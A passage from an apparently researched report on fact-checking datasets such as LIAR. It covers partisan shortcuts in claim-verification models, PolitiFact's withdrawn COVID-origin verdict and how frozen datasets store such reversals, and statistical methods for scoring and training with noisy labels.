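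Wang tested party together with the text of LIAR's statements, but not party alone. Ostermeier's table allows a rough estimate of how accurately party alone would predict ratings. With six ratings, the best rule is to answer "False" for every Republican and "Half True" for every Democrat. With two labels, counting Half True as true, it is to answer "false" for every Republican and "true" for every Democrat.

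| Rule | Six ratings | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best single answer for everyone | 24.1% | 60.8% |
| Best answer for each party | 29.7% | 63.8% |

The party rule ignores the statement, yet its 29.7% accuracy is higher than the 27.0% that Wang's text-only network scored on LIAR. The comparison favors the rule, because the two were tested on different statements and the rule was chosen using the same data it was scored on. Still, it shows that accuracy is weak evidence that a model has understood a claim. With two labels, the rule gets all 90 of the Republicans' true statements wrong and labels all 44 of the Democrats' false ones as true. Reporting accuracy separately for each party's true and false statements would reveal these errors.

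For famous politicians, the name is a much stronger clue to the verdict. If Half True again counts as true, always answering "false" for Trump and "true" for Obama and Clinton would be right on about 1,438 of 1,904 statements, or 76%. Giving the same answer for all three would be right on at most 52%. These are extreme cases, but they are also the three politicians PolitiFact has checked most. Anyone who tests a model with the speaker's name included should report the accuracy achievable from the name alone.

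Deleting the speaker's name and party may not stop a model from inferring the party. Card and colleagues could still predict party from PolitiFact's articles after removing the obvious clues. Topic is also a clue, since most PolitiFact articles about immigration concern Republican speakers and most about guns concern Democrats. A model trained on these verdicts could learn to rate immigration claims as false more often, even without seeing who made them.

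The selection example shows what this does to a model's answers. The dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements from the first party, so a model that learns its proportions starts with odds of 1 that a statement from that party is false. For the second party it starts with odds of 3. Suppose it then finds evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true, which halves the odds:

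| | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of "false" learned from the dataset | 1 | 3 |
| Odds after the evidence | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Model's probability that the claim is false | 33% | 60% |
| Correct probability | 11% | 11% |

The model accepts one claim and rejects the other on identical evidence, even though the two parties are equally accurate and all its training labels were correct.

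If Republicans do make more false statements, using the speaker's party could improve a model's accuracy. But the model's verdict would then depend on the party as well as the claim, and a true statement by a Republican would need stronger evidence to be rated true than the same statement by a Democrat. Researchers can measure this effect by changing only the stated party and counting how often the verdict changes, as *Unequal Verdicts* did with gender.

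They can also remove the shortcut by training on the same proportion of true and false statements from each party. This works whichever explanation is right, because party no longer predicts the label. But it can't correct labels that PolitiFact got wrong by applying different standards.

### Political lean without fact-checkers' verdicts

A model can also pick up a political lean from data that contains no fact-checkers' verdicts. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied *reward models*, which score text so that developers can train another model to produce text with higher scores. They trained reward models of three sizes to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets:

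- TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw untruthful answers from language models
- FEVER, which contains claims based on Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of science questions
- about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the study

Fulay and colleagues then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, usually by a wider margin in larger models. The margin was wide on labor unions, but on taxes and the death penalty the right-leaning statements scored higher.

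The cause of the models' left lean is still unknown. Political material in the training data doesn't seem to explain it, since the researchers found such material in only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and removed it before training. They also tested whether true statements and left-leaning ones happen to share a style, by training a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. That model showed a similar lean on the AI-written facts but no consistent pattern on the other three datasets. The lean may come from what the models learned before this training, since the researchers started from Pythia, a family of models already trained on large amounts of text.

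This complicates any attempt to detect bias in PolitiFact by training a model on its verdicts and testing the model's politics, but it isn't evidence about PolitiFact's fairness. A left lean in the trained model could come from the original model, or from training on facts of any kind. To attribute it to the verdicts, researchers would have to train a second copy of the original model on nonpolitical facts and compare the two.

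The test statements are also mostly opinions about policy, and GPT-3.5 wrote them, so it may have made one side sound better. A model that prefers a left-leaning opinion on unions could still judge factual claims about unions correctly. A more direct test would use factual claims that are easy to check, with equal numbers of true and false claims favoring each party, and compare how often the model rejects each side's true claims.

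## The COVID-origin verdicts and other reversals

Dataset builders usually copy a verdict once, but fact-checkers can change it later. In May 2021, PolitiFact withdrew one of its fact-checks on the origin of COVID-19 and added notes to two others.

### One verdict withdrawn, two kept

On 15 September 2020 Li-Meng Yan, a virologist and former postdoctoral fellow at the University of Hong Kong, told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the coronavirus "is a man-made virus created in the lab". PolitiFact rated this Pants on Fire the next day. Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, reasoned that altering the virus would have left evidence in its genome, and that there was none. He relied heavily on *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, a March 2020 paper by five virologists who concluded that the virus was not a laboratory construct. He also quoted health authorities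 who had said the virus didn't come from a lab, and noted that it was unclear whether anyone had peer-reviewed Yan's paper.

PolitiFact removed the check from its database on 17 May 2021. In an editor's note, it explained that its sources had included researchers who asserted that the virus could not have been manipulated, and that other scientists now disputed this more widely. Pending a more thorough review, PolitiFact considered Yan's claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". The original article, including its Pants on Fire ruling, is still online below the note.

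The two checks that received notes on the same day kept their ratings:

| Claim | Original rating | After 17 May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Yan: the virus is man-made and created in a lab | Pants on Fire (September 2020) | removed from the database |
| Natural News, an anti-vaccine website: scientists engineered the virus in a lab | False (February 2020) | False |
| WorldNetDaily, a conservative news site: new evidence ties the creation of COVID-19 to research funded by Anthony Fauci | False (February 2021) | False |

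PolitiFact withdrew its verdict on Yan's claim but kept its verdict on Natural News's, though the two claims were almost the same. The different reasons given for the ratings may explain this. PolitiFact's *Health misinformation site promotes conspiracy about coronavirus* (2020) bases its verdict on a lack of evidence, since no researcher who had analysed the virus had concluded that anyone engineered it. Under PolitiFact's burden-of-proof rule, that is still a reason to rate the claim False, even if engineering is possible. In the Yan article, Funke went further and wrote that the genome ruled out manipulation. PolitiFact could have lowered Yan's rating to False instead of removing it, and it doesn't explain in its notes why it treated the two claims differently.

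The WorldNetDaily headline combines several claims. Kim (2021) confirmed in *No, Dr. Anthony Fauci did not fund research tied to COVID-19 ‘creation’* that the US institute headed by Fauci had awarded $3.4 million to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, which paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology $598,500 over five years. Whether the money funded *gain-of-function* research, which can make a pathogen more infectious or deadly, depends on the definition. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, thought that some techniques in one of the resulting papers seemed to qualify. But he was certain that this work had not created the COVID-19 virus, because the genetic sequences differed. PolitiFact's False rating applies to the alleged link with the virus's creation, not to the funding.

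The US government has since made a similar claim. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), then led by Tulsi Gabbard, released documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which is close to the headline that PolitiFact rated False. But Çebi Demir (2026) reported in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that nobody had independently verified the documents and that the intelligence agencies had reached no definitive conclusion. A claim-verification system that trusts government websites could still take the release as strong evidence against PolitiFact's label.

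### Engineering, accident and deliberate release

People often use "lab leak" for three claims: that scientists engineered the virus, that it escaped by accident, and that someone released it on purpose. An accidental escape doesn't require engineering. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist, told PolitiFact that a researcher could have caught the virus from an animal in a remote area and carried it to Wuhan. Yan alleged both engineering and deliberate release in her interview, but PolitiFact rated only the engineering claim.

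The most detailed international assessment comes from the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), which the World Health Organization (WHO) set up in 2021. The table compares its findings in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) with PolitiFact's position in the articles discussed here and with the views of US intelligence agencies.

| Claim | PolitiFact in 2020 | SAGO in 2025 | US intelligence agencies |
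|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists engineered the virus | False and Pants on Fire | no scientific evidence favoring this over natural changes | most thought it probably not engineered, with low confidence; two saw too little evidence to judge (2021) |
| It escaped by accident | possible, not rated | neither ruled out nor proven; animal origin better supported | divided (2025) |
| Someone released it deliberately | no credible evidence, not rated | not among its four hypotheses | not developed as a biological weapon (2021) |

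The argument over engineering is partly about the furin cleavage site, an unusual feature of the virus. Researchers have added such sites to viruses in gain-of-function experiments, so some people find this one suspicious. Kristian Andersen, one of the virologists behind the *Proximal Origin* paper, responds that distantly related coronaviruses also have them. SAGO also found that the mutations and recombination in question occur naturally in coronaviruses.

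In 2021, the closest known relative of SARS-CoV-2 was RaTG13, a bat virus that the Wuhan institute had collected. Its genome is 96% similar, which leaves about 1,200 differences. Robert Garry, another of the *Proximal Origin* virologists, said that gain-of-function research couldn't close that gap and would need a virus at least 99% similar. This is a good argument against RaTG13 as the starting point, but it doesn't rule out a closer virus that the lab never disclosed. SAGO is still asking governments for information about any laboratory work on immediate precursors of the virus.

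Some government scientists took engineering more seriously. An internal genomic analysis at the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2020 found it plausible that an engineered virus had escaped from the Wuhan institute, according to *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* by U.S. Right To Know, a group that obtains government records through lawsuits. That finding is much weaker than Yan's statement that the virus is man-made, which remains unsupported, though nobody has disproved it.

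PolitiFact acknowledged the possibility of a lab accident early on. In *What we know about the source of the coronavirus pandemic*, Funke (2020) wrote that the genetic evidence against a man-made virus didn't rule out the escape of a virus that researchers were studying. He repeated this in the Yan check. But that article also used officials' statements that the virus hadn't come from a lab as evidence that nobody had engineered it, which blurred the distinction between a lab escape and an engineered virus.

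SAGO considers an animal origin the best-supported explanation for how the pandemic began. The Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan played a significant role in early transmission, and genetic traces show that traders there sold several wild species that could have carried the virus. But nobody has identified the animal that infected people, and the known bat viruses are too distantly related to be the direct source. SAGO couldn't properly assess the possibility of a laboratory accident because China hadn't supplied staff health records or biosafety documents from Wuhan's laboratories. In *COVID's origins*, published in Nature in February 2026, 23 of SAGO's 27 original members maintained that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin but doesn't make it certain.

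US intelligence agencies disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident. U.S. Right To Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a memo of 17 January 2025 in which the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy favored a laboratory-related origin, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored a natural one. The FBI had reached its view with moderate confidence and the Energy Department with low confidence, according to ProPublica. The CIA also had low confidence and considered both origins plausible, CBS News reported. News reports at the time said the CIA's change of position was not based on new intelligence, so an official assessment can change without new evidence.

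None of these assessments supports deliberate release. SAGO's fourth hypothesis contains the words "deliberate manipulation", but it describes scientists altering the virus on purpose and then accidentally losing control of it. A model that matches keywords could easily misclassify this as Yan's allegation. In September 2020, Funke quoted the Defense Intelligence Agency as finding no credible evidence of intentional release, and the agencies' 2021 review also concluded that Chinese officials had no advance knowledge of the virus.

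### Was the Yan verdict wrong in 2020?

Fact-checkers can reverse a verdict for three reasons: it was wrong given the evidence at the time, new evidence arrived, or the world changed. The virus's origin is a past event, so a change in the world can't explain the reversal in the Yan case, but it is harder to tell which of the other two reasons does.

PolitiFact published its new position in *Debating the origins of the COVID-19 virus* (Kim and Kertscher, 2021) on the day of the withdrawal. Three days earlier, 18 biologists writing in *Science* had called for an investigation that took both natural and laboratory origins seriously. A WHO team had visited China without finding an infected animal at any market. Both developments make a laboratory accident easier to believe, but they add no evidence that the virus was engineered.

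Kim and Kertscher's main point about engineering was that highly skilled gain-of-function research can leave no traces, so a genome without traces can't completely rule out engineering. This argument relies on facts about laboratory methods rather than a discovery about the virus, so a critic could have made it in September 2020. On this reading, Funke's inference from "no sign of manipulation" to "manipulation is ruled out" was already too strong.

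In PolitiFact's defense, Funke was reporting what prominent specialists had published. A journalist has little basis for overruling virologists on what a genome can reveal, and few scientists publicly disputed the point at the time. If expert opinion counts as evidence, the evidence did change between September and May.

PolitiFact's own rule supports the first reading, because it rates a statement on the information available when the speaker made it. Under that rule, doubts that emerged later would justify a withdrawal only if they revealed a flaw in the original reasoning. The verdict probably overstated a sound conclusion. Yan had said she could present "solid scientific evidence", and neither SAGO nor PolitiFact has found any for her claim.

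PolitiFact's withdrawal of its Pants on Fire rating therefore isn't evidence that Yan was right. A developer who responds by changing the label from false to true would replace an overconfident label with a worse one. "Not enough information" fits the current evidence best. The Truth-O-Meter has no such rating, which may be why PolitiFact had to explain its new position in a note. On Snopes's scale, the claim could have moved to Unproven.

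Fact-checkers didn't all change course in 2021. Two months after PolitiFact's withdrawal, Snopes' *The ‘Occam’s Razor Argument’ Has Not Shifted* (2021) argued that the case for a lab leak rested on speculation, innuendo and misread research. The two positions don't directly contradict each other, because PolitiFact had withdrawn a verdict on whether the virus was engineered, while Snopes was discussing a leak. Someone who files both under "lab leak" would see a conflict that may not exist.

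PolitiFact's main scientific source, the *Proximal Origin* paper, is still under attack. The Los Angeles Times column *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026) describes a letter in which Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, asked for an investigation into the paper's authorship and suggested retracting it. He alleges that Fauci and two other science leaders may have helped write it without being named. Andersen denies this. Hidden authorship would be a breach of scientific integrity, but it wouldn't change the evidence from the virus's genome, so a retraction on those grounds wouldn't make Yan's claim more likely to be true. However, both Funke's and Kim's articles would then be citing a retracted paper.

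### New evidence and a changed world

A verdict can go out of date within days when new evidence arrives. Snopes rated the DMX vaccine claim Unproven three days before PolitiFact rated it False. In other cases, it's hard to tell whether the evidence has changed or the situation the claim describes has changed.

In June 2014, international inspectors announced that the last of Syria's declared chemical weapons had been removed. A fact-checker that summer could reasonably have rated as Mostly True the claim that all of Syria's chemical weapons had left the country, while noting that nobody could rule out undeclared ones. In April 2017, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun.

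If Syria had hidden some of its weapons in 2014, the statement was false from the start, and the attack was new evidence of that. If Syria had given up everything and later made more, the statement was true at the time. The attack alone doesn't show which happened. A fact-checker can withdraw the verdict without deciding, but a dataset builder has to decide before correcting the label.

Barack Obama's promise "If you like your health care plan, you can keep it" raises a different problem, because when he campaigned on it in 2008 there was only his proposal, not a law, to compare it with. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010, and in late 2013 insurers told millions of people that they were cancelling policies that didn't meet the law's requirements.

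One could read the sentence as a description of the 2008 proposal, which didn't set out to take people's plans away. On that reading, a favorable early verdict could be correct, and a harsher one in 2013 would be about how the law worked in practice. One could also read the sentence as a guarantee, which the cancellations show was wrong. A careful fact-checker might have doubted that guarantee from the start, since insurers and employers had always been able to change the plans they offered. Nieminen and Sankari would probably call a claim like this uncheckable in 2008, because it was about the future.

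### What a frozen dataset keeps

A frozen dataset stores the old verdict in all these cases. Whether that is a label error depends on why the verdict changed and what question the label is supposed to answer. This table assumes that the new verdict is correct:

| Reason for the reversal | What did the evidence support at the time? | Was the statement true when made? | Is the same sentence true today? |
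|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict was wrong on the evidence of the time | new verdict | new verdict | new verdict |
| New evidence arrived | old verdict | new verdict | new verdict |
| The world changed | old verdict | old verdict | new verdict |

The stored label in the first row is wrong for any use, so a dataset builder should correct it. In the second row, the old label suits a test that limits models to evidence from before the claim, as AVeriTeC tries to do, but it would penalise a model that searches today's web and finds the right answer. In the third row, the old label remains correct if the model is given the date of the statement. LIAR doesn't store that date, so a model trained on it can't determine whether "you can keep it" refers to a proposal, a new law or a law whose effects are known.

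The Syria statement belongs in the second row if the government hid weapons and in the third if it made new ones. The two rows differ only in whether the statement was true when made, which is presumably what most users of a true-or-false dataset want to know.

PolitiFact handled the three COVID checks differently, which also affects what a scraper collects. A scraper that copied the Yan check in the eight months before its removal got the label Pants on Fire. One that copied the database afterwards would probably get no entry. One that used an old list of links would reach the archived article, where PolitiFact describes the claim as "in dispute" in a note but still rates it Pants on Fire in the last paragraph. The other two checks yield False before and after, and a dataset that stores only the claim and the rating omits the note.

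Several of the datasets described earlier can't contain the Yan verdict. LIAR and MultiFC predate it, LIAR-New starts in late September 2021, and X-Fact has no English claims. LIAR2, AVeriTeC and VeriTaS cover September 2020, so they could include it. DeVerna and colleagues' collection also covers that period, but it runs to October 2024, long after PolitiFact removed the check from its database, so it may not include the verdict.

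Labeling the claim again wouldn't necessarily help. AVeriTeC's annotators could choose "not enough evidence" for Yan's claim, but they would work from Funke's article and from pages published before the interview. The *Proximal Origin* paper was the obvious source, and an annotator who relied on it could reasonably choose "refuted".

Metadata can go out of date separately from the label. PolitiFact's profile page *Li-Meng Yan* appears to list no ratings for her. A speaker history in LIAR's format would have shown one Pants on Fire rating before the removal and five zeros afterwards. In LIAR, five zeros indicate a True label, so combining the old label with a newly collected history would give a model opposite signals about the same claim.

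An outdated label also rewards a model for repeating an outdated verdict. Suppose a test contains Yan's claim with the label "false". A model that repeats the verdict from the September 2020 article would be marked right, while one that uses PolitiFact's later note and answers "not enough information" would be marked wrong. A newer model is more likely to have such notes in its training data, so it could lose points on old claims for giving up-to-date answers.

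### How often fact-checkers reverse a verdict

None of the datasets and studies described so far measures how often fact-checkers withdraw or change their verdicts. The three COVID checks can't be used to estimate a rate, because PolitiFact revisited them during a public controversy over their subject. The closest figure comes from Lee and colleagues' comparison of Snopes and PolitiFact, where timing explained the different ratings in 13 (1.9%) of the 692 pairs not known to be mismatched. But that figure compares two organisations, and it leaves out cases where both published early and both later turned out to be wrong.

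Researchers could measure reversals by comparing copies of the same archive from different years. Wang had downloaded LIAR's statements from PolitiFact by early 2017, and DeVerna and colleagues scraped the site again in 2024. Researchers could check whether each LIAR statement has the same rating in the later copy, has a different one, or is missing. They would need to check the missing ones by hand, since statements can also be missing because of a website redesign or a scraping error. A single recent copy isn't enough, because withdrawn checks are the most likely to be missing from it.

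A random sample of 300 old verdicts would be enough to set a useful limit on how often a fact-checker changes them. If the fact-checker had changed none of the 300, researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding no changes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. In a collection the size of DeVerna and colleagues', 1% would still be about 246 labels.

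A measured reversal rate would cover only the verdicts that fact-checkers had revisited. PolitiFact reopened the Yan check because the origin of COVID-19 had again become a major political issue, with a Senate hearing and national press coverage. An equally mistaken but obscure verdict about a state budget could stay in the archive indefinitely because nobody had a reason to reopen it.

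## Scoring and training when some labels are wrong

Wrong labels can come from withdrawn verdicts, from unproven claims that a fact-checker rated false, and from verdicts on whether someone changed position that a dataset stores as truth ratings. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the labels.

### The effect on a score

Suppose every claim is either true or false, a model judges a share *a* of the claims correctly, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, its answer matches the label when both are right, with probability a(1 − e), or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e. So

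measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With model accuracy a = 0.97 and label error rate e = 0.05, the expected score is 0.9215 + 0.0015 = 0.923. A second model that copies every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100% but is right only 95% of the time, so choosing between the two by score selects the less accurate model.

Solving the equation for *a* gives a correction:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

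| | Right answers | Measured accuracy | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with unrelated mistakes | 97% | 92.3% | 97% |
| Model that copies the labels | 95% | 100% | 105.6% |

The correction fails for the copying model because it assumes that the model and the labels err independently. An accuracy of 105.6% at least makes the failure obvious. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) uses impossible estimates of this kind as a warning that classifiers' errors are correlated. But a plausible estimate can also be wrong. If *s* is the share of claims on which the model and the label are both wrong, then, whether or not the errors are independent,

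measured accuracy = a − e + 2s

If 5% of claims are mislabeled, a model that is right on 90% of claims and repeats the label's error on 3% of them scores 91%, which the correction raises to 95.6%. Without knowing *s*, a researcher who measures 92.3% can say only that the true accuracy is between 87.3% and 97.3%. To narrow that range, someone has to recheck a sample of the claims.

Label errors that are independent of the models' errors don't reverse rankings, except by chance. If the label error rate is e, each extra point of true accuracy adds 1 − 2e points to the score, so the gaps between models shrink. One way of counting disagreements between fact-checkers implies a 15% error rate, which would reduce a three-point lead to 2.1 points. Rankings can reverse when a model shares the labels' errors, which is likely if it has trained on the fact-checker's archive or can find the verdict with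 a search.

Reversals also happen when the labeller is stricter with some models than with others. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compares automated checkers' estimates of how often language models make factual errors with reference error rates. On one set of news articles, the checker MiniCheck-Roberta estimated error rates of 26.3% for Llama 2 70B and 25.4% for Mistral 7B, while the reference rates were 4.8% and 13.5%.

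*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured how scores change when people correct the labels. The researchers took 1,749 examples from 14 datasets in which the task is to decide whether a document supports a statement. This is close to claim verification, though the labels aren't fact-checkers' verdicts. Four language models flagged possible errors, three more model-based checks narrowed these to 344, and the researchers read those by hand. They corrected 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all examples) and removed 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%).

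| Model | Macro F1 before | Rank before | Macro F1 after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |

Some of MiniCheck's fall may come from how the researchers chose which labels to recheck. They only reread examples where at least one of four large language models had disagreed with the label, so they couldn't find wrong labels that all four models agreed with. They left those four models out of the ranking, but other large language models probably make similar judgments and would benefit from the same corrections. Rankings don't always change this much. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that accepting additional correct answers on a set of difficult images raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the ranking of 103 models changed little (rank correlation 0.90).

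### The effect on training

Random label errors do less harm in training than expected. Suppose 90% of the claims of some kind are true and 5% of the labels are flipped at random. By the same formula, 86% of these claims will have the label "true". A model that learns this proportion will be slightly underconfident, but "true" is still its best answer. This assumes that the model learns the general pattern, but a large network can also memorise individual wrong labels. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that accuracy on clean examples then drops significantly.

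Systematic errors don't cancel out as random ones do. If a fact-checker rates every unproven accusation false, the model learns to do the same, however many examples it sees. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares the two kinds of error on a different task, choosing the right option for a message. It estimates that wrong labels on 3.5% of the training data would lower accuracy by about 0.1 points if they were spread randomly and 1.3 points if they were between easily confused options. Disputes between Half True and Mostly False are more like the latter.

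A test set from the same archive won't reveal the problem. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) points out that when one mechanism labels all the data, high test accuracy may only mean that a method has fitted that mechanism's systematic errors. Researchers can therefore tolerate more errors in training labels than in test labels, provided the errors are close to random. Similarly, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) considers items with no stable best answer usable for training on preferences but poor for ranking models.

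### Distance on the rating scale

Accuracy counts every mismatch equally. A researcher can instead number PolitiFact's ratings from 0 for Pants on Fire to 5 for True and average the distance between the model's rating and the label (the *mean absolute error*). If PolitiFact rates a claim Half True that deserved Mostly False, a model that answers Mostly False is then off by only one point. This reduces the effect of disputed labels in the middle of the scale, where fact-checkers disagree most.

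This assumes that all the steps between ratings are the same size. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) explain in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* why the order of the ratings doesn't justify that assumption. From the order alone, one can't even assume that calling a Pants on Fire claim False is a smaller error than calling a Mostly False claim True, though PolitiFact's definitions suggest that it is much smaller, since Pants on Fire differs from False only in ridiculousness. Sahitaj and colleagues merged Pants on Fire and False because they were interested only in truthfulness.

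The spacing between ratings can decide which model scores better. Suppose that on 100 claims, model A's only mistakes are 30 Pants on Fire claims that it rates False, and model B's only mistakes are 20 Half True claims that it rates Mostly False. With equal steps between ratings, B has the lower error, at 0.20 compared with 0.30 for A. If the two lowest ratings are merged, A has the lower error, at 0 compared with 0.20 for B.

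Roitero and colleagues also tested how well people without fact-checking training can reproduce the scale. They had ten paid online workers judge each of 120 statements from LIAR, 20 for each rating. The workers' average scores were nearly the same for Pants on Fire and False statements, and no two neighbouring ratings differed significantly. When they merged PolitiFact's ratings into two groups, true and false, the average scores of the groups were clearly different. This suggests that the six ratings are not evenly spaced and are hard to tell apart, although 20 statements per rating is a small sample for detecting small differences.

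Language models have a similar problem. *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (2024) had a GPT model score LIAR statements from 0 to 100. The scores matched 67.0% of the labels when there were two labels, but only 28.6% when there were six and the researchers divided the scale into six equal parts. They note that the parts should be unequal under PolitiFact's definitions. A prompt that used PolitiFact's scale did no better, at 26.6%, so equal spacing isn't the only difficulty.

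### Numbered ratings and balanced samples

Researchers can number the ratings without assuming equal steps between them. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, code PolitiFact's ratings from 0 to 5 to test models that help reorder social media feeds by credibility. They use the numbers only as cutoffs, counting every claim below a chosen rating as misinformation, so any other six increasing numbers would give the same results. Equal spacing would matter only if they averaged or subtracted the ratings.

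Dividing fact-checker verdicts into acceptable claims and misinformation still requires a cutoff. The usual cutoff counts Half True as acceptable, but all seven model setups tested correlated best with the labels when Half True counted as misinformation.

The researchers also balanced their sample, taking 200 claims for each rating from January 2021 to October 2024, except True, for which they found only 165. Balancing prevents a model from scoring well by always answering "false", and it provides enough claims to measure performance on the rare ratings. But it changes the mix of ratings within the true and false sides. With the usual cutoff, Mostly False makes up a third of the false side in the balanced sample, compared with about 14% in LIAR-New, which comes from the same period.

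Suppose a model recognises 95% of Pants on Fire claims as false, 90% of False ones and 60% of Mostly False ones. It would catch 82% of the claims with these three ratings in the balanced sample and 87% in LIAR-New's proportions. The balanced figure is better for comparing models across the whole scale, while the LIAR-New figure is closer to how often the model would catch the false claims PolitiFact checks. Readers can calculate either figure if researchers publish the score for each rating.

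### Training on several ratings

If two fact-checkers rate a claim Half True and a third rates it Mostly False, most datasets would store Half True. *Soft-label* training keeps the proportions instead. The model's target is 2/3 for Half True and 1/3 for Mostly False, and training minimises

loss = −Σ q × log p

where *q* is the share of raters who chose each rating and *p* is the model's probability for it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the raters' shares, so the model learns to be unsure where the raters disagree.

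*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compared soft labels with single labels on three datasets of images and text. Soft labels gave the same or better accuracy and reduced the KL divergence between the models' probabilities and the annotators' by 32% on average. The datasets didn't include professional fact-checkers' verdicts, and a claim rarely has more than one of those.

Crowd workers could supply more ratings, but those in Roitero and colleagues' experiment hardly agreed. Their *Krippendorff's alpha*, a measure similar to kappa that works for many raters, was between 0.07 and 0.13. Targets made from such ratings would contain a lot of guesswork. Soft labels also give weight to mistakes. If the third fact-checker chose Mostly False after misreading a table, the model is trained to assign some probability to Mostly False because of that error.

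### Estimating each rater's reliability

Some raters make fewer mistakes than others, and one can estimate how many without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for doing this with patient records. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, which gives a first estimate of each rater's error rates, and then alternates between two steps:

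1. For each claim, calculate the probability of every possible answer from the ratings and the current estimate of each rater's error rates.
2. Re-estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their ratings with those probabilities.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Suppose the current estimates are that fact-checker A is right 95% of the time and that B and C are each right 70% of the time. A rates a claim false, while B and C rate it true. If true and false claims are equally common, the odds that the claim is true are

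(0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.29

This is a probability of 22%, so the method sides with A against the majority.

The method assumes that raters' verdicts are independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. Fact-checkers don't meet this assumption. PolitiFact's reporters read other organisations' fact-checks, so two matching verdicts may come from one investigation. The method would count them as two independent verdicts, and could rate two organisations that copy each other as the most reliable.

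It also needs many claims that several raters have checked. With two raters and two labels, the data provide three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: the share of true claims and two error rates for each rater. With three raters, there are seven proportions and seven unknowns. A longer rating scale makes the problem worse, because each rater has L(L − 1) unknown error rates on a scale with L ratings, or 30 on PolitiFact's scale. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets, and Lim found only 77 statements that both PolitiFact and the Post had checked.

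Crowds are a better source of overlapping ratings. Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues (2018) collected about 13,000 crowd labels for a related model that predicts whether claims are true, described in *An Interpretable Joint Graphical Model for Fact-Checking From Crowds*. Using crowds brings back the problem of raters with little expertise, but a method that estimates reliability can give less weight to the least reliable raters.

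### Keeping only the claims on which fact-checkers agree

A simpler approach is to discard every claim on which two fact-checkers differ. If each is independently wrong at rate *e* and there are two labels, the error rate among the remaining claims is

e² / ((1 − e)² + e²)

For e = 0.15, this is 3%, a fifth of the original rate. But the filter can't remove shared mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) lists these among the sources of error in claim verification and gives the example of two annotators making the same mistake about an ambiguous claim.

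The filter would also discard most of the data. After merging neighbouring ratings, Lee and colleagues found 556 pairs of Snopes and PolitiFact claims whose ratings agreed, which is less than 5% of the Snopes collection. The remaining claims are easier, since fact-checkers agree most on clear falsehoods. Suppose a model is right on 95% of 700 clear claims and 60% of 300 ambiguous ones, or 84.5% overall. If the fact-checkers agree on all the clear claims and half the ambiguous ones, the model's accuracy on the remaining claims is 88.8%, even though the model hasn't improved.

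Seo and colleagues' scores rose by 8 to 13 points partly because they removed ambiguous examples, and they don't report how much of the rise came from correcting labels. One solution is to report scores with and without the ambiguous examples. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which checks numbers in papers written by AI, gives results for one annotator's labels and then for only the claims on which two annotators agree. A large difference between the two means that the result depends on contested cases.

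### Allowing "not enough information"

A "not enough evidence" label gives unproven claims a correct answer, but annotators have to assign it, as AVeriTeC's did. If the model can choose the label but no claim in the dataset has it, every abstention is scored as an error.

Excluding abstentions from the score lets a model raise its accuracy by answering only easy claims. When GPT-4 was allowed to abstain on LIAR, it rated little more than a quarter of the statements. Accuracy on the answered claims needs to appear next to the share of claims the model answered.

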